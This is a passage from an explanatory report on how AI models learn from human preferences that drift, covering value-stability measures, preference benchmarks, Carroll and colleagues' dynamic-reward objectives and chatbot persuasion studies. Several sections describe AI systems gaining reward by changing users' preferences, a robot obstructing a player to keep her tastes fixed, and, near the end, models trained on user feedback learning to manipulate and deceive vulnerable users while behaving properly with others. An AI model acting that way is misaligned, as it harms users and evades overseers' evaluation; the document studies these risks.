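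For the 55 people whose answers varied while their models stayed stable, both approaches can pool the sessions so that the slips cancel out, then use the priorities that remain. The agreement criterion would need the slips filtered out first, as with Nora's choices.

The two approaches differ for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures. Aggregation will still produce a ranking, but who gets the kidney may depend on the weights, and if much of the variation is noise, the ranking will partly reflect chance. A search for stable components may find too little to choose between the patients, even though a donated kidney must be used soon.

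Keswani and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why some people keep relying on many features. They may not have formed a settled view yet, in which case a learner should show them more cases and try to learn the view they eventually reach. Or they may think that such a serious decision deserves fresh thought every time. The learner could then use their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them.

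### Why the choices do not explain themselves

The shift towards fewer features can also be interpreted in two opposite ways. A tired participant may consider only waiting time because it saves effort, in which case developers would do better to use her earlier answers, which she gave while considering every feature. But a participant who has worked through two hundred cases may have realised that waiting time is what she really cares about, in which case her later answers are the better guide. Both participants make the same choices in the same order. Keswani and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity is a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and that developers also need people's reasons.

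This is a smaller version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since fatigue and reflection could each explain the same record of choices. But a researcher who can arrange the choices is better able to distinguish the two. She could give participants a week off and then ask them to decide ten cases instead of sixty. If they started using the neglected features again, that would point to fatigue, and if they didn't, reflection would become more plausible. More choices would not establish whether a participant was right to stop caring about drinking, or whether she would endorse the simpler rule if someone described it to her.

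The reasons people give can conflict with the values inferred from their choices, and a learner then has to decide which to believe. The researchers invited everyone who finished five sessions to describe their strategy and rank the eight features. These reports did not always match the priorities that the models had inferred from the participants' choices.

### Years instead of days

Five sessions took a little over eight days on average, a short time for a person's values to change, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger shifts over longer periods. When researchers follow basic values such as security or benevolence for years, "stability" can mean two things. Rank-order stability is high when people keep their positions relative to one another, for example if those who care most about security at 25 still care most about it at 45. Average change is whether the group's average rises or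 falls. The table uses invented ratings of the importance of security.

| Person | At 25 | At 45, if everyone moves together | At 45, if people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Eli | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If all five people's scores shift by the same amount, their rank order stays the same even though everyone has changed. The average stays at 4 if four of them trade scores with one another, even though those four have changed. Someone who reads only that "values are stable" needs to find out which measure the claim refers to.

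Random errors in people's answers largely cancel out in a large group's average, but they change how people rank relative to one another. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, scores from two dates will correlate at only about 0.8 even if nobody's values change. A researcher who observes a correlation of 0.6 can divide it by 0.8 to estimate that people's true values correlate at 0.75 across the two dates.

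The time-gap test also works on these correlations. A correlation that is below 1 after two weeks and then stays level suggests noise or moods, while one that keeps falling over the years suggests that people are changing in different directions. The test misses any change that everyone shares, because adding two points to every rating does not change the correlation.

An assistant needs to learn whether Nora still ranks her own values in the same order, and neither measure shows this. Suppose she rates security at 5 and novelty at 6, and over twenty years everyone's rating of security rises by two points while ratings of novelty stay the same. Rank-order stability is perfect for both values, yet Nora now puts security first. The assistant can use group figures to estimate how soon an old record may be out of date, but it needs Nora's own answers to find out what she now prefers.

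### Preferences before and after an event

An assistant mostly deals with smaller matters than broad values such as security and benevolence. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate 52 everyday preferences, on subjects such as food, daily routines and risk, in seven surveys over thirteen weeks. In each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again in the next survey.

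The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this standard, 17.5 per cent of the 470 events they analysed changed preferences. The figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 70 per cent with a threshold of one point and 7 per cent with a threshold of four.

The estimate also includes noise. If each rating had a 13 per cent chance of moving three points for no lasting reason, and the ratings moved independently, about 18 per cent of events would pass the test without having changed anything. The data could help to show whether 13 per cent is realistic, because participants also reported which of their plans fell through. Li and colleagues left those events out of their estimate. Repeating the calculation for the cancelled plans would give a noise floor, and only the excess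 above it would be good evidence that the experiences made a difference. The participants were also an unusual group, with 87 per cent working in data annotation or AI training and nearly all under forty.

### Testing AI models on known changes

Real conversations rarely reveal when a preference changed, so Li and colleagues built a test in which they control the changes. Their software simulates a user with a set of preferences and sometimes adds a life event that changes several related ones. It then generates six months of conversations between the user and an assistant. The user mentions the event without stating her new preferences, though later conversations may reveal them.

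In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes to be encouraged with stories. Her restaurant later burns down, she wins an award, and by the end of November she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate in December, she asks for a confidence boost. The AI model being tested has to choose which of five replies she would like best, and one of them tells a story.

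There are 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, and 59 per cent of the questions concern a preference that has changed. The best of 25 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent that guessing would give. Scores below chance were possible because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations, which removed those with easily guessed answers.

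All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 points. When they chose wrongly on a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 25 per cent expected if their errors were spread evenly. Most of the difficulty lies in working out what the user prefers at all, since the models averaged only 27.9 per cent even when nothing had changed.

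A smaller test of 200 questions isolates the problem better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent with the full history and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 per cent. Neither improved when the researchers removed all the irrelevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated her new preference then raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The two models evidently had more trouble inferring the new preference from the event and the conversations after it than finding the right passage.

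Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 10 points lower on changed preferences when a keyword search supplied only the ten turns from the history that best matched the question's wording. The search found the crucial conversation less often than random selection would have, because a conversation about a fire or a diagnosis seldom contains the words in a later question about conversational style.

It is not clear that a good assistant should always infer a new preference from an event. Even when human judges saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference for only 87 per cent of 60 sampled questions. The judges were also choosing among five descriptions of the user after the event, which is easier than deciding unprompted that anything has changed. In the human surveys, more than four fifths of events did not produce a change of the size the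 researchers were looking for. An assistant that assumed a new job or a house move had not changed most tastes would have been right about most of those participants, but it would do badly on a test in which most questions concern a change.

The simulated users are also easier to model than real ones, because their underlying preferences stay constant until an event replaces them, with no slips or moods in between. HorizonBench therefore tests whether a model can infer a new preference from what has happened to someone, but not whether it can tell a new preference from a slip or a passing mood.

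*PersonaMem-v3* starts from real, noisy social media behaviour and uses a rule to separate noise from change. An explicit action such as a like counts for one point, and an implicit one such as lingering over a video counts for half. A long-term preference enters a user's profile only once it scores at least 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needs only 3. The method treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as possible signs of a shift. Besides the reinforced and fading preferences, it classes 8 per cent of the histories as emerging, meaning a new interest grew over the month of data.

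Such a rule is practical, but it settles by definition the question the time-gap test is meant to answer. Marek would have to like about twenty vegetarian posts before his new conviction counted as a long-term preference, however certain he was on the first day. A bad month could produce enough clicks to count as one too. The data are also limited because, to protect privacy, their suppliers pooled the histories of people with similar interests in groups of roughly ten and sampled artificial users from each pool. An apparent change of mind in one user may therefore be a switch from one person's clicks to another's.

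The benchmark's test of tracking changes mostly concerns interests that expire. After a user has finished planning a cruise, for example, the assistant should stop steering its answers towards cruises. The highest score, 79.7 per cent, came from GPT-5.5 when it kept a written summary of the user and revised it as new activity arrived. The lowest, 56.9 per cent, came from the same model when it stored separate dated facts and retrieved those that resembled the question. About half of its answers then relied on an outdated preference. How an assistant stores its records can therefore matter as much as which model it uses. Across all the benchmark's tasks, which include recommending posts and replying to messages, the best system scored 53.7 per cent.

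### Asking again after the consequences

An assistant could go back and ask a person instead of inferring a change from old conversations. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* proposes doing this after people have had time to act on a chatbot's advice. Its browser extension, BITE, asks for a rating straight after a conversation about a practical matter such as travel, shopping or homework. If the person later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows her the old exchange and asks her to rate it again.

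Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 conversations, lowering it in 32 of them. They changed their relevance rating in 54, but raised it in a third of those.

The direction of a person's revisions can help distinguish changed values from noise, but simple disagreement rates don't record it. If her ratings only vary randomly around a fixed level, she should revise them upwards about as often as downwards. A strong tilt one way suggests that something happened between the ratings. It isn't proof, because someone who starts by giving the top mark can only go down. The sample was also only eight people, and the fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five ratings (p = 0.045). The researchers call the findings exploratory.

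Interviews helped explain the revisions. One participant, relying on a chatbot, had confidently told her colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it no longer existed. She had presumably corrected a factual mistake rather than changed her values, so a learner has good reason to prefer her later rating under either approach. A learner that aggregates selves gets a more useful rating from a self who knows how things turned out, and one that looks for stable components can discard a judgement based on a false belief.

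The case for the later rating is weaker when the person has learned nothing new. If Nora's assistant asks her on Saturday whether she is glad she watched the series on Tuesday evening, her weekend self will answer, and that self has always preferred seeing friends. Her regret may reflect what the evening was like, or only which self is answering. The assistant could learn more by asking her again on another weekday evening. If both selves regret the series, the evening was probably disappointing.

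A larger study could separate noise from the effect of consequences by randomly assigning participants to two equal groups. Everyone would rate an answer and then rate it again after the same delay, but one group would do so before acting on the answer and the other after seeing the results. Disagreement between ratings in the group that had not acted would measure noise and moods over that interval, and any extra disagreement in the other group would be due to the consequences. Asking people why they changed a rating would add the reasons that Keswani and colleagues found missing from choices.

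Repeated questions can also change the judgements they are meant to record. One BITE participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed whatever she told it, and she decided to take its praise less seriously.

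## When the AI can change the preferences it learns

If a few survey questions can change how someone judges a chatbot, an assistant that plans Nora's evenings for a year has far more opportunity to change her preferences. It may also have an incentive to do so. If its developers reward it for satisfying her, it can succeed either by learning what she wants or by changing it. Aggregating her selves and keeping her stable preferences are both harder to defend when the assistant helps determine which selves exist.

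### A model in which rewards move

AI researchers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward function scores each step, and the system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

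Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, in which the reward function can change too. Each step works like this:

1. The world is in a state s, and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges what the system does.
2. The system takes an action a.
3. The world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so one action can change both.
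4. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and any of these can score the step, including one that the person does not have at the time.

In effect, each reward function belongs to a self, who uses it to judge every moment, including those when the person has a different reward function. A reward function is reachable if at least one policy gives the person some chance of adopting it. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reachable reward function.

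Writing one reward function that treats Nora's mood as part of the world would not remove the ambiguity, because someone would still have to decide whether the rested Nora or the tired Nora should judge an action that turns one into the other. The ambiguity remains even though, in this model, the designers already know every reward function and how each action moves the person between them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

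In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. His two selves rate the actions as follows.

| | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer. Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing. The case is therefore normatively ambiguous.

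One compromise is to rate each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment, then add up the ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and it is the same sum that Pettigrew rejected in Aneri's case. Natural Bob rates the first act of influence at −100, but that act turns him into influenced Bob, who rates every later one at 100.

| Number of steps | Total if left alone | Total if always influenced |
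|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing the person yields more real-time reward over any horizon longer than two steps. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a person has two possible reward functions and can switch from the first to the second but never back, causing the switch yields more real-time reward over a long enough horizon whenever the average reward afterwards is sufficiently higher than the best average without it.

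A defender of the sum might reply that natural Bob's −100 is too small. If he dreads becoming a believer for ten steps, he should rate the first step at −1,000. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop, because each gains by exaggerating. The dispute is about how to put the two Bobs' ratings on one scale.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the idea while she is tired, but the nudge makes her energetic, and then she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's. Many people would forgive the trainer but not the system that converted Bob, yet a rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike. A rule based on how each preference arose could distinguish them, but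 it would need information that the ratings don't include.

### The reluctant poet

If the problem is that the system gains from Bob's later ratings, its designers could evaluate it only by his initial reward function. This protects Bob as long as he starts in his natural state. If he is already a believer when the designers record his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. This lock-in may persist even if the designers record his preferences again every month, because the system will have kept him a believer, and as a believer he will ask to stay one.

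Fixing the initial reward function doesn't remove the incentive to influence someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he will hate the life and rate each further step at −10. An assistant that optimizes the original Derek's reward function will encourage him to start writing and to continue indefinitely, because that is what the original Derek wanted. It would do the same if the later rating were −1,000, since it ignores the ratings he gives after becoming a poet.

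### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. The last two columns show what the system would do under each objective for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek, who starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | How it treats the selves | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever the person is at each step | Aggregates | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
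| Final reward | The self at the end | Privileges one | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Privileges one | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the system | Aggregates | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter how preferences evolve | Aggregates, within a limit | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
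| Myopic reward | The current self, looking one step ahead | Privileges one | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | A self the designer considers correct | Privileges one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self | Requires agreement | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. In Bob's case, a single step is enough to favor converting him, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100 and the final reward leaves out natural Bob's objection. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles this objective, since people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. They compare recommender systems trained on long-run engagement to real-time reward.

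A system trained on myopic reward ignores the future, so it can't plan to gain reward later by changing the user. But it also ignores the later harm from tactics that work immediately. For example, a news feed can win a click today with a sensational headline and leave the reader disillusioned with the feed tomorrow. A system with a longer horizon would avoid the headline, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

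Someone who wants to keep only the stable component of a person's preferences would most naturally choose the privileged reward objective, with the stable component as the privileged self. Carroll and colleagues put the doughnut-shop method of Evans and colleagues in this group. The objective works well if the designer has chosen the right self. But the designer still has to justify that choice, and the objective can still push a person away from the privileged preferences, as Derek's case shows.

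### Letting every possible self object

ParetoUD avoids choosing among the selves. The letters stand for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if, for every reachable reward function θ,

expected total by θ under the policy ≥ expected total by θ under inaction

ParetoUD lets the system influence a person's preferences only if every reachable self considers the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one self without being worse for another.

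Inaction always passes the agreement criterion, and sometimes nothing else does. Each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's total falls by 110 compared with leaving him alone, so natural Bob blocks it. Tired Diana blocks the trainer's nudge in the same way. In such cases ParetoUD does nothing, which is also a decision with consequences. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very conservative, and suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

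The definition also gives a veto to selves who could exist only if the system manipulated the person. Suppose the system could show Bob a careful history of a disputed event, which natural Bob would rate at 20 and influenced Bob at −150. Natural Bob prefers seeing the history to being left alone, and influenced Bob has never existed. The system is still not allowed to show it, because influenced Bob, the believer it could have created, would object. A system with more power to change people could create more selves, so it may face more vetoes even if it never uses that power.

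Even with so many vetoes, ParetoUD can permit influence that looks bad. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he rates his situation at −1. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration that he aims for three. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he now drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because the original Charlie gets the two units he wanted, and the anxious Charlie would be no happier drinking one. But the anxious Charlie rates his new situation at −5. Each self compares action with inaction by its own standards, so both can approve a change that makes a mildly dissatisfied person miserable.

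### Weights that follow the selves

Real-time reward aggregates a person's selves, weighting each by how long it exists. Carroll and colleagues do not describe it this way, but their model implies that such weights reward a system for creating selves who are easy to satisfy.

Nora's evening self rates the series at 9 and the feed at 1. Suppose ten evenings of nothing but the feed would make her rate it at 10. Over a hundred evenings, showing her the series would score 100 × 9 = 900, while changing her would score 10 × 1 + 90 × 10 = 910. An assistant that maximizes the total would therefore put her through ten evenings she rates at 1 and replace her tastes, for a gain of about 1 per cent. The new self gets nine tenths of the weight only because the assistant created and maintained it.

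Weights fixed in advance remove that incentive. Suppose the designers give Nora's present evening self 80 per cent of the weight and the feed-loving self 20 per cent, whether or not the second ever exists, and that the feed-loving self would rate the series at 2. The series scores 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 every evening, and the feed scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Changing Nora no longer raises either score. With fixed weights, the AI leaves Bob's preferences alone if his natural self has more than about 65 per cent of the weight, and this threshold is the same for three steps as for three thousand.

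This is also an inference, and it holds only if the weights belong to particular sets of preferences. If the designers instead give 20 per cent of the weight to whatever preferences Nora has next year, the assistant still gains by making those preferences easy to satisfy. Pettigrew's rule has this weakness because it counts only the selves who exist in each possible future.

Fixed weights don't prevent every kind of influence, either. An assistant with all its weight fixed on the original Derek still talks him into a life he hates. The designers also have to list the possible selves beforehand, so Marek's conviction that eating meat is wrong would have had no weight if nobody had foreseen it.

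### Stability compared with what?

If developers reward an assistant for serving preferences that last, it can game the reward by preventing existing preferences from changing. For example, it could have kept Marek's preferences steady by hiding the argument against eating meat from him.

Carroll and colleagues show how this could happen in a cooking game that a person plays with a robot. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished plates, but in this version of the game, doing a task makes her like it more. At some point it would be convenient for her to carry an onion to the pot, and doing so would raise the team's score. A robot that serves her initial preferences still has a reason to block her way, because she might come to like handling onions. If it did, her preferences would stay the same, so an observer who saw only a record of them would find nothing wrong.

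It follows that stability should be judged against how a person's preferences would have evolved without the system:

effect of the system = change with the system − change without it

Suppose Nora's average rating for studying would have risen from 5 to 7 as her course became more interesting, but her assistant keeps her so entertained that the rating stays at 5. A simple stability test would show no change, but by the formula, the assistant has lowered her rating by 2.

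Carroll and colleagues use a similar comparison to define influence. They call the no-system baseline the natural reward evolution, and measure it by what would happen if the system always took an action that amounts to doing nothing. This baseline is hard to know because Nora lives only one version of her year, and nobody can observe the other. What doing nothing means is also unclear for a feed, which has to show something. In their main example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by readers' votes would probably show it, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Removing the whole service gives a different baseline. In a randomised study that Kanwal and Tran cite, people who left Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed less news and became less polarised.

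Switching a system off may also not return people to where they would have been without it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a deployed system. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching to the algorithm made people who had been using the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. It also moved an index of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The researchers found no significant effect on which party people identified with.

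Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. A small sample probably doesn't explain this, since the group was about three times as large as the other. The researchers think it happened because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so differences between the people may also explain some of the asymmetry. But anyone who measured the algorithm's influence only by switching it off would have concluded that it had none.

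### Experiments with chatbots

Randomised experiments can estimate the baseline for a group, but not for any individual member. Such experiments on chatbots suggest that some of the changes a chatbot causes disappear within minutes, while others last for weeks.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied 200 American adults who gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After advising on each dilemma, they answered a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think and not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text that AI models had written about the dilemma.

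The researchers scored how much each person favoured values concerned with their own interests over those concerned with other people. On a six-point scale, this score rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more in the chatbot groups than in the group that read the text. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference was close to zero. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time on the dilemma may account for part of the shift. Because the reading group also saw AI-written text, the study measures only the added effect of conversation, not the whole effect of using AI.

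A method that keeps only the stable components of a person's values would be right to discard a brief shift like this one. But developers often collect ratings right after a conversation, when the chatbot may have just changed the values they are trying to learn. Someone who accepts the job in those few minutes will also live with the decision much longer than they hold the values that led to it.

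The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

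| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the persuasion. One weakness of the design is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate things again. The neutral conversations do little to control for this drift because their ratings began near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the sample is small and the finding needs replicating. If it holds, an assistant that accepted any preference lasting two weeks would accept these preferences,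 even though a chatbot with hidden instructions produced them.

Longer use can change what people want from AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of the language model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model behave as if it were seeking or avoiding a personal relationship with the user by adding an adjustable amount of a fixed pattern to its internal activity. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

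At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions reported a 5.83-point stronger wish for future AI companionship. A single conversation had no significant effect on this wish a month later. The month of relationship-seeking conversation had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

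Kirk and colleagues also classed 23 per cent of the daily users as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended. Much of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so the figure may partly reflect the end of the study. But the pattern is a problem for both approaches. A wish that strengthens over a month looks like part of a person's stable component, and an aggregation that measures satisfaction by continued use would count it as success. Only a learner that measured wanting and liking separately would detect that wanting had risen while liking fell.

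In these chatbot experiments, researchers chose how the models behaved. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could produce manipulation without anyone asking for it. Language models trained to earn approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the vulnerable ones. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. But if a deployed system learned to target users this way, an ordinary trial could easily miss it, because moving 2 per cent of users by 20 points changes the average by only 0.4 points.
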